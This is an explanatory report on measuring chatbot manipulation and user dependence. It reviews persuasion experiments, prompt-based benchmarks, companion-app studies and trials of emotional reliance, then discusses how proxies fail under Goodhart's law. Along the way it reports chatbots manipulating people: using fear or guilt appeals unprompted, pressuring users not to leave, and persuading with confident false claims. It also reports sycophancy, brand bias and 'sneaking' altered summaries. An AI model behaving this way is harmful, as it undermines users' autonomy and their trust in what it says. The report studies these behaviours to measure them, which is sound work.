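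Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it maligned a group or raised doubts about the people and institutions around the participant. No cue was significantly related to what participants did afterwards.

The researchers didn't assign individual cues at random, so their correlations can't establish whether appeals to fear and guilt caused resistance or were a response to it. People may resent a chatbot that tries to frighten or shame them, or the model may have used these appeals when a participant was already resisting.

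Akbulut and colleagues had noted that a strong link between cues and outcomes would make the cues a usable test before release, but they found no such link. A company that wants to know how often its model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds therefore has to measure each separately. This makes testing harder, because a judge can count cues in thousands of test conversations before release, while a human trial needs participants, an ethics review and a lot of time.

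The outcome measure has a different weakness. It also counts honest persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". No group of human participants talked to a model that argued its case openly and fairly, so the experiments can't isolate what manipulation added. The two chatbots had similar results in public policy, which suggests that manipulation didn't add much there. The measure also counts changes that weren't harmful. The model argued for the safe fund in some conversations and the risky one in others, and a participant who sensibly moved to the safe fund raised the score as much as one who moved to the risky fund.

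The researchers also point out that they tested only one-to-one text conversations and left out companionship, romance and mental health. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's announcement of the study, King (2026) describes it as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world". She also notes that the behaviour took place in a controlled setting and does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, which is a more accurate account of what the study can support.

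### Experiments that count changed minds

Much larger experiments have measured persuasion without testing whether it was manipulative. In 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This average reflects a move from 5 to 45, which a count of flipped beliefs would miss.

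Models were more persuasive when told to use facts than when told to use psychological techniques. Those told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to reframe the issue in terms of the participant's moral values did worse than both. Giving a model personal information about the participant, which many people fear, added only about 0.4 points. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

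None of the eight cues covers an ordinary false statistic, although misrepresenting information to bypass someone's reasoning is manipulation under DeepMind's definition. The judge could therefore flag almost no manipulation when a model wins an argument by making many confident, partly false claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000.

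When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether they felt the other side had made things up.

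In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. This measure would also count a swindler's success, although most people would be pleased with the result here.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. An analyst who measures persuasion minutes after a chat, as Akbulut and colleagues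 did, should therefore describe the result as an immediate effect. Measuring the effect of a single conversation may also reveal little about the effect on someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

### Tests made of prompts

Prompt tests are cheaper because they need no human participants. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for *dark patterns*, a designers' term for features that steer users against their own intentions. They put 660 prompts to 14 models and had three other language models label the replies. The prompts covered six categories:

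- brand bias, such as ranking the developer's own model above its rivals
- user retention, which here means fostering a false sense of friendship
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphization, or passing for a person
- harmful generation, such as advice on committing crimes
- sneaking, which means changing the meaning of a text while claiming to summarize or rephrase it

On average, the labelers found a dark pattern in 48% of replies. Rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common category, at 79%, and sycophancy was the least common, at 13%. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a chatbot.

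The researchers wrote the prompts to draw out bad behaviour, so the 48% doesn't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The figure also depends on which categories are included. One of the six, harmful generation, covers responses such as advice on committing a crime, which is dangerous but doesn't manipulate the person who asked for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both average 48% across all six categories, but without harmful generation, Gemini's average rises to 50% and GPT-4 Turbo's falls to 44%.

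Kran and colleagues also found that the Gemini labeler was more lenient than the others towards Gemini models on brand bias. This favouritism is visible because the study used three labelers from different companies rather than one. They say that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the replies can only show that a model favours them, not that anyone designed it to.

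Another kind of prompt test counts attempts to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried to persuade on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and did so less often on plainly harmful subjects. By the time of the follow-up, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini models had become worse. Trying to persuade on a merely controversial subject isn't obviously a fault, since a student preparing for a debate may want that. Trying to persuade someone to join a terrorist group is bad whether or not it would work.

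### Saying goodbye to a companion app

A narrower definition can make manipulation much easier to count. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied only the moment when a user says goodbye. It counted a reply as manipulative if it used an emotional appeal or similar pressure to keep the user from leaving. Because the user has said she wants to leave, researchers can tell whether a reply works against her wishes without guessing at her deeper values.

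The researchers tested six popular apps that offer artificial friends or partners. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people read 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The mildest was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The other five were tempting the user with a reason to stay, complaining of neglect, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye and refusing to let the user go.

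PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The two readers agreed almost perfectly, whereas there were disputes over DeepMind's eight cues. Short replies to one kind of message are much easier to classify than every turn of a political argument.

The headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. It is also a share of goodbyes, not of all conversations. In the three other sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye. If the same were true of the five apps, a manipulative goodbye would occur in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

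Some readers will also doubt that the mildest tactic, replies such as "You're leaving already?", is manipulative, since an affectionate relative might say the same thing. This type made up about a third of the manipulative replies, and leaving it out could lower the 37% to about 25%. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the apps' business models explain the pattern, because most of the apps earn more when people stay longer. That is plausible, and the result for Flourish fits it, but one exception among six apps is weak evidence. A model might also have learned clingy replies from the human conversation it was trained on, without anyone at the company asking for them.

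To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive a reply chosen at random. When the companion replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four tactics tested had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did.

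The paper's abstract says engagement rose by up to 14 times. In the published averages, only the number of messages rose by anything like that much, while the time people stayed rose about sixfold and the number of words sevenfold. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of these people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed, but curiosity and anger did for some of the tactics. An analyst who counted only minutes or messages couldn't tell this kind of engagement from satisfaction.

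### What companies did with the measures

In September 2025, before it published its nine experiments, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "Critical Capability Level", its term for a threshold of dangerous capability. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

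This definition is based on results, although the company's researchers define manipulation by its method. A model might meet the definition by changing minds on a large scale with good arguments, depending on how the company interprets "misused", but not by constantly trying and failing to frighten people. The human trials are therefore more direct evidence of whether a model meets the threshold than the cue counts are.

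Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and machine learning research. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold. That judgment depends on what "substantially" means in the threshold's definition. In the finance experiments, of the people the explicitly steered model argued against, 65% moved most of their imaginary money to the other fund, compared with 35% of those who read cards. The difference is large, but it was measured with imaginary money and a single conversation. King describes the threshold as exploratory, which seems right while so little is known about how such results carry over to real decisions.

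Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026, and version 3.1 still lists harmful manipulation under misuse. That category fits a propagandist who tells a model to manipulate people, but it is a worse fit for the 8.8% of replies in which the model used manipulative cues without being asked.

By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent document. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. These measures may well prevent some harm, but they don't set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI has promised to act. Under that version of the framework, no persuasion result could put a model over a threshold.

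## How is dependence measured?

A chatbot can make people dependent without manipulating them. Being useful, agreeable and available at any hour may be enough. Counting manipulative replies would miss this kind of dependence, so most measures are based on what happens to the user.

"Dependence" can refer to at least four conditions: using a chatbot heavily, being attached to it, being unable to stop using it despite harm, and losing a skill or the habit of judging for oneself. A person can have any one of these without the others, and the obvious proxy for each misclassifies some people.

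Time spent with a chatbot is an unreliable measure of dependence. It would count a translator who uses one all day for work but miss a man who talks to one for only fifteen minutes a night and has stopped answering his brother's calls.

An analyst can measure attachment by asking people whether they think of the chatbot as a friend, but the answers can be misleading. Someone who names her car may say yes without being attached to the chatbot, and a lonely teenager who is attached may be too embarrassed to admit it.

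Failed attempts to quit are a reasonable proxy for inability to stop. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who tried to give up Character.AI and found it emotionally hard, including one who felt they had abandoned the characters. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that constant preoccupation with the chatbot was the most common symptom in the accounts it analyzed. Such accounts show what the problem looks like but not how common it is, because people without it have little reason to post. Counting failed attempts also misses anyone who has never tried to stop, and it includes people who went back only because the chatbot was useful.

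The proxy for loss of skill or judgement is a test taken without the chatbot. A programmer who never had the skill would score low and be wrongly counted as having lost it. The test would also miss a doctor who scores high because they can still read a scan, but who no longer checks the chatbot's answer.

### Reliance and healthy engagement

OpenAI defines emotional reliance as exclusive attachment that harms the rest of a person's life. A widower who tells ChatGPT about his day before going out to play bridge may be fond of it, but nothing else in his life suffers, so his use should count as what OpenAI calls healthy engagement.

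OpenAI wants to distinguish reliance from other emotional use because it believes ChatGPT can give people a supportive place to work through their feelings and encourage them to turn to friends, family or a professional. If every affectionate message counted as reliance, a company could improve its figures by making the model cold to lonely people. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer a definition that excludes most use, but the distinction would make sense without one.

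The definition is hard to apply because a chat is unlikely to mention what the user has given up, such as a bridge club. In OpenAI's example of a conversation that indicates emotional reliance, a user tells the model that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. Someone with that preference may still see plenty of real people. OpenAI's published estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment likewise doesn't measure what, if anything, those users have lost as a result.

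OpenAI's pre-release test avoids this problem by grading the model's replies instead of the user. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model checks whether the replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. The test therefore can't show whether any user is dependent on the model.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT, covering ordinary conversations and an experiment with volunteers.

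For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Each of the 25 classifiers is a prompt with one question for a language model to answer. Five broad classifiers look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, problematic use and possible dependence. If any of them detects a sign, narrower classifiers check for particular cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user "honey". This order saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion, but the narrower classifiers never run on conversations that the broad ones miss.

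The researchers focused on "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations, which would not have been visible in an average over all users.

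The classifiers detect emotional language, which isn't the same as dependence. A user who asks for support may get it and feel better without becoming dependent. Phang and colleagues validated the classifiers against only a small set of internal examples. Among about 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is encouraging, but people who are open about their feelings would probably be open in both a survey and a chat.

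Such data can easily mislead, as a comparison of voice and text shows. In an early sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the experiment, where the researchers decided who used voice, the text conversations had the most emotional content. At least part of the original difference probably arose because people choose voice when they already want a more personal conversation, not because voice makes them more emotional.

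### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) gives the full account of the experiment. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice.

They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some participants got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. The two assignments together made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

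Four questionnaires measured the outcomes, which were loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it), and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

The table gives the regression coefficients, adjusted for earlier scores, age, gender and time spent. A dash means that the paper reports no reliable difference. The last column uses a different unit, so its numbers aren't comparable with the others.

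| Outcome | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open topic | More daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people | – | – | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The differences between assigned conditions are small. The largest, for the engaging voice, is at most about a tenth of a point on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. The average score after the first week was only 1.45, so there was little dependence to change. The trial is better evidence about slight shifts in ordinary users than about people in serious trouble.

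Participants decided for themselves how long to talk to ChatGPT, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The last column therefore doesn't establish that more time with ChatGPT makes people lonelier and more dependent, though an executive is likely to remember it because it seems to. For example, someone who lost his job in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely he was at the start wouldn't remove that link.

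The adjustment for time also complicates the results for voice. People with a voice chatbot used it for an average of 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time therefore means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who may differ in other ways. In any case, the advantages of voice faded among people who used it for longer.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but saw slightly less of other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. Only 981 of the 2,539 people the researchers recruited completed the study, so the results could have been different if the others had stayed.

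### Wanting without liking

A trial can reveal more if it separately measures whether people enjoy a chatbot, want to go back to it and benefit from it. Research on addiction distinguishes "liking" from "wanting" because people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction in two trials with 3,534 British adults. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or the University of Oxford.

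The researchers varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user, using a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction by an adjustable amount. At one extreme the model was formal and distant, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

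In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic, either personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could access earlier chats.

People rated the warmer models more engaging than the colder ones, but the difference shrank over time. On a 100-point scale, it fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth.

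Wanting, by contrast, increased. Its main measure was *separation distress*, the sadness participants felt each week when conversations ended. It was 6 points higher with the warmer models and rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People who had talked to the warmer models were also keener to seek AI companionship in future.

People who used warm models and people who used cold ones showed no detectable difference in emotional or social health. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm model, though this effect shrank over time. A survey given only at the end of a chat would have recorded the better mood without showing that it brought no detectable lasting benefit.

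These effects were usually strongest with moderately warm models, since people found the warmest version off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 existing models for warmth, and the typical 2025 release fell between the trial's unaltered and moderately warm models.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, but that figure is an odds ratio, which implies a rise from roughly 28% to 44%. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to a month or a single conversation. On average, participants weren't reliably more likely to say goodbye to warmer models than to colder ones, so politeness may explain many of the goodbyes.

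The researchers then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. 23% had come to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. The number fell to 11 when the warm model discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed politics.

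The published ratios imply that the pattern appeared in about 25% of people with a warm model and 21% of people with a cold one. A deliberately distant model seems unlikely to have made a fifth of its users dependent, so many of these cases are probably ordinary fluctuations in people's ratings. It would therefore be a mistake to report that 23% of users became dependent. The difference between the two groups is more informative, because people were assigned to the models at random.

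### Taking the chatbot away

Giving people a chatbot for a month reveals little about those who have relied on one for years. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned each person to stop for either two weeks or a single day, and used a browser extension to block the main services.

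The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and interacted with more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had begun asking relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. The researchers found no reliable change in emotional state or general well-being.

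The trial also casts doubt on time spent as a proxy for dependence. Giving up AI reduced loneliness, but the reduction was no larger among people who had used it for many minutes a day than among lighter users. It was larger among people with older accounts.

Self-reports of AI use may also be inaccurate. Two weeks after the ban, people who had been banned from using AI for two weeks reported using it less than those banned for one day, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no reliable difference between the groups.

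People who couldn't stop were unlikely to take part, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Nearly a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group used AI anyway, even though it cost them an $80 bonus. This may be the trial's closest measure of inability to stop, but an urgent deadline at work could also have led them to use AI. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%).

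*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) looked more closely at withdrawal in ten South Korean knowledge workers who depended on chatbots. They went without chatbots for four days and could write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot. A diary can show which moments of the day people find hard, but ten people are too few to estimate how common the difficulty is.

A chatbot may also change how people experience each other's company, which the questionnaires in the MIT trial didn't cover. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and found that the sycophantic one made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding. Someone affected this way might see friends as often as before and report no attachment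 to the chatbot.

### What the questionnaires ask

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) lists six questionnaires for measuring dependence, including the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale from the MIT trial and a six-item scale adapted from one on social media addiction. The questionnaires divide dependence up differently, so a company can't compare its result on one with a rival's result on another.

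The LLM-D12 is useful because it measures instrumental and relational dependency separately, with six statements on each. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) prints the English version. One instrumental statement is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and one relational statement is "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". People rate their agreement from 1 to 6. The two scores should distinguish a programmer who can't work without a chatbot from a teenager who confides in one every night. But people who are merely satisfied with the model would also agree with some statements, such as the one about feeling more rewarded when completing tasks with it.

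*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing scales with young adults' own sense of being dependent. The items it reports range from "I rely too much on AI chatbots" to "AI chatbots are exciting". The second item doesn't distinguish well between dependent people, who may well find chatbots exciting, and the many people who find them exciting but could easily stop using them.

Researchers have also used questionnaires to study what precedes problematic AI use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults after a year. Those who had started with stronger practical, social, entertainment or escapist motives for using AI later reported more problematic use. How much they used AI to manage their feelings explained more of this link than how often they used AI.

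The finding supports the case against treating frequency as harm, but it partly follows from the wording of the questions. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale includes turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is already an emotional use. Suh and colleagues also left out the scale's items on feeling anxious without access and failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar topics. Their score therefore measures being unable to stop less than the scale's name suggests.

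### Testing people without help

Researchers can detect missing skills by taking away people's help and testing them. Questionnaires are a poor way to do this, since people who always have help may not notice what they can't do alone.

In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas.

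The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic describes the AI group's score as "17% lower", which understates the gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score.

Scores seemed to depend on how engineers used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. The engineers chose how to use it, however, and those who were keener to learn may have asked better questions.

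The AI group in this trial learned less about a library that was new to them, but nobody lost a skill they already had. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the result may not predict what participants would know a month later. To show skill loss, an analyst would need to start with people who can do the task unaided and follow them for much longer.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask AI for help. After that phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This comparison is weaker than Anthropic's because participants chose whether to ask, and people who find puzzles difficult presumably ask more often.

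Companies can't easily replace these tests with usage data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such data show people using existing abilities much more readily than acquiring new ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill acquisition by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to elite competitions. But Codeforces doesn't enforce any limit on AI help, so even contest results may reflect it.

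### Reliance that helps

Some reliance on chatbots may be no more harmful than reliance on glasses. A housebound woman who talks to a chatbot every evening because nobody visits might score high on attachment and miss it badly during an outage, but still be better off with it.

Some evidence supports this view. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness companion improved in well-being compared with those who didn't have the app. In another study, though, daily texting with a chatbot relieved loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person.

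On this view, reliance counts as harm only when a person has lost control of it or something else in her life suffers. This rule seems right, and OpenAI's definition largely follows it. The rule does require evidence that the user benefits over time, because the British trial found that people can feel better after each chat yet show no improvement over a month.

Harmless attachment is also worth measuring because it shows who would be hurt if the company changed or withdrew the model. Some of the teenagers on Reddit were distressed because Character.AI had removed characters they were close to. A count of harmful reliance the week before the removal might have missed them.

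The best proxy depends on which condition worries the executive and how soon the company must decide.

| Proxy | Cost | Delay before a result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Very low, because the company already has the records | About a day | Counts heavy but controlled use and misses short, compulsive use |
| Self-report scale | Low; Suh and colleagues paid $20 a person | Days for a single survey, weeks or months to detect change | Embarrassment, and items that satisfied users also agree with |
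| Transcript classifier | Moderate to build and check, then low per conversation | Days, once real conversations exist | Detects emotional language but not its effect on the rest of the user's life |
| Distress on withdrawal | High; Zhao and colleagues paid up to about $100 a person | Days to weeks | The most dependent people may refuse to take part, and anyone may miss a useful tool |
| Unaided performance | High, because each skill needs its own test | About an hour for learning, months or years for loss | A low score may mean that the person never had the skill or doesn't need it |

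## How can a proxy mislead, and how is it tested?

Every proxy for dependence has some error, and the analyst needs to know whether that error is large enough to change the decision. Some proxies never track the concept, while others track it well until people or a model's training process start optimizing the number. A check before launch can expose a proxy that never worked, but it can't guarantee that a working proxy will remain accurate.

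Suppose a company measures dependence by the share of conversations in which the user says they need the chatbot. This invented metric, the *need rate*, is easy to measure and to explain to an executive, but it could mislead in most of the ways that real proxies do.

### Health spending in place of health need

American hospitals run programs that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex health needs. Many hospitals choose these patients using commercial software that gives each patient a risk score. One widely used product predicted patients' future health spending and used it as a proxy for how much care they would need. This seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more to treat.

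*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment in its extra-help program. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the software scored them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

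Spending understated Black patients' needs, but average spending could easily have hidden this. Black patients in the sample cost more per year than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they also had more active illnesses (1.9 on average against 1.2). Spending per illness was therefore about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that spending even looked like an effective proxy by some measures of predictive accuracy.

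The need rate could fail in the same way. If teenagers type "I need you" as a joke more often than pensioners do, they will look more dependent even if both groups are equally dependent. The analyst therefore has to check the metric within each group, because a good overall result can hide a bad one for one group.

### When the measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a reliable statistical pattern is likely to break down when people try to use it to control something. He was writing about monetary policy, but *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the problem into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

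*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because choosing the best score also selects for lucky errors. In the simplest model, M = G + error, where G is the true quantity and M is the measurement. Suppose a company builds many versions of its chatbot, and the average version has dependent users in 2% of its conversations. This true rate has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.2 percentage points across versions. The need rate, which is the measurement, equals the true rate plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The true rate and the error both follow bell curves.

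On average, the fraction of a measured difference that is real equals the variance of G divided by the sum of the variances of G and the error, which here is one half. A version with a measured need rate of 1.6% looks 0.4 points better than average, but we should expect it to be only 0.2 points better, with a true rate of 1.8%. If the team tries many more versions and finds one that scores 1.4%, its expected true rate is 1.7%. The new version is probably better than the earlier one, but the metric now overstates its advantage over the average by 0.3 points instead of 0.2.

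Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, says it appears to be the easiest type to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. These claims are compatible, since the analyst can halve the improvement before she reports it and still not know which version is best.

The damage also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, a better score still brings some real improvement on average. If they are mostly small but occasionally enormous, the version with the best score is likely to have an enormous error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this difference in the tails is critical. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization of the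 proxy is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a proxy works in the ordinary range but fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so the link between its readings and storm damage changes when the damage is greatest. Among ordinary chatbots, a lower need rate might go with less dependence. But a chatbot with a need rate near zero might change the subject whenever users become emotional, and the analyst would have had no such chatbot in the data she used to establish the link.

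In *causal Goodhart*, somebody acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. For example, a teacher can change her pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, if the app offers "I need you" as a suggested reply, the company could lower the need rate by removing the button, without making its dependent users any less dependent.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other people with goals of their own. A product team whose bonus depends on a low need rate could make the app start a new conversation after every ten messages. The rate would fall because there would be more conversations, even though users would say they need the chatbot just as often. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras and found that people were breeding cobras for the money.

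Training can put the same pressure on a metric without anyone intending to cheat. A company that rewarded its model for a low need rate might get a model that steers people away from the phrase. User approval is also a risky target. People rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude above average, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

### A suppressed symptom in place of survival

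A 1980s trial of heart drugs is a much grimmer example of a proxy that failed when doctors acted on it. After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, and doctors knew these people were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors could reasonably hope they would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, including only those whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. This selection favored the proxy. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

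Extra beats could predict death without causing it, for example if damaged heart muscle led to both. Suppressing the beats would then leave the damage in place. This could explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why more than twice as many people died. The drugs must also have done some harm that counting extra beats didn't measure. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these beats in patients with mild or no symptoms does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

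The investigators discovered this only because they counted deaths as well as heartbeats. A company that trains its chatbot to lower the need rate would also have to measure something else, such as whether users still see their friends, to find out whether the training helped.

### Seven checks on one metric

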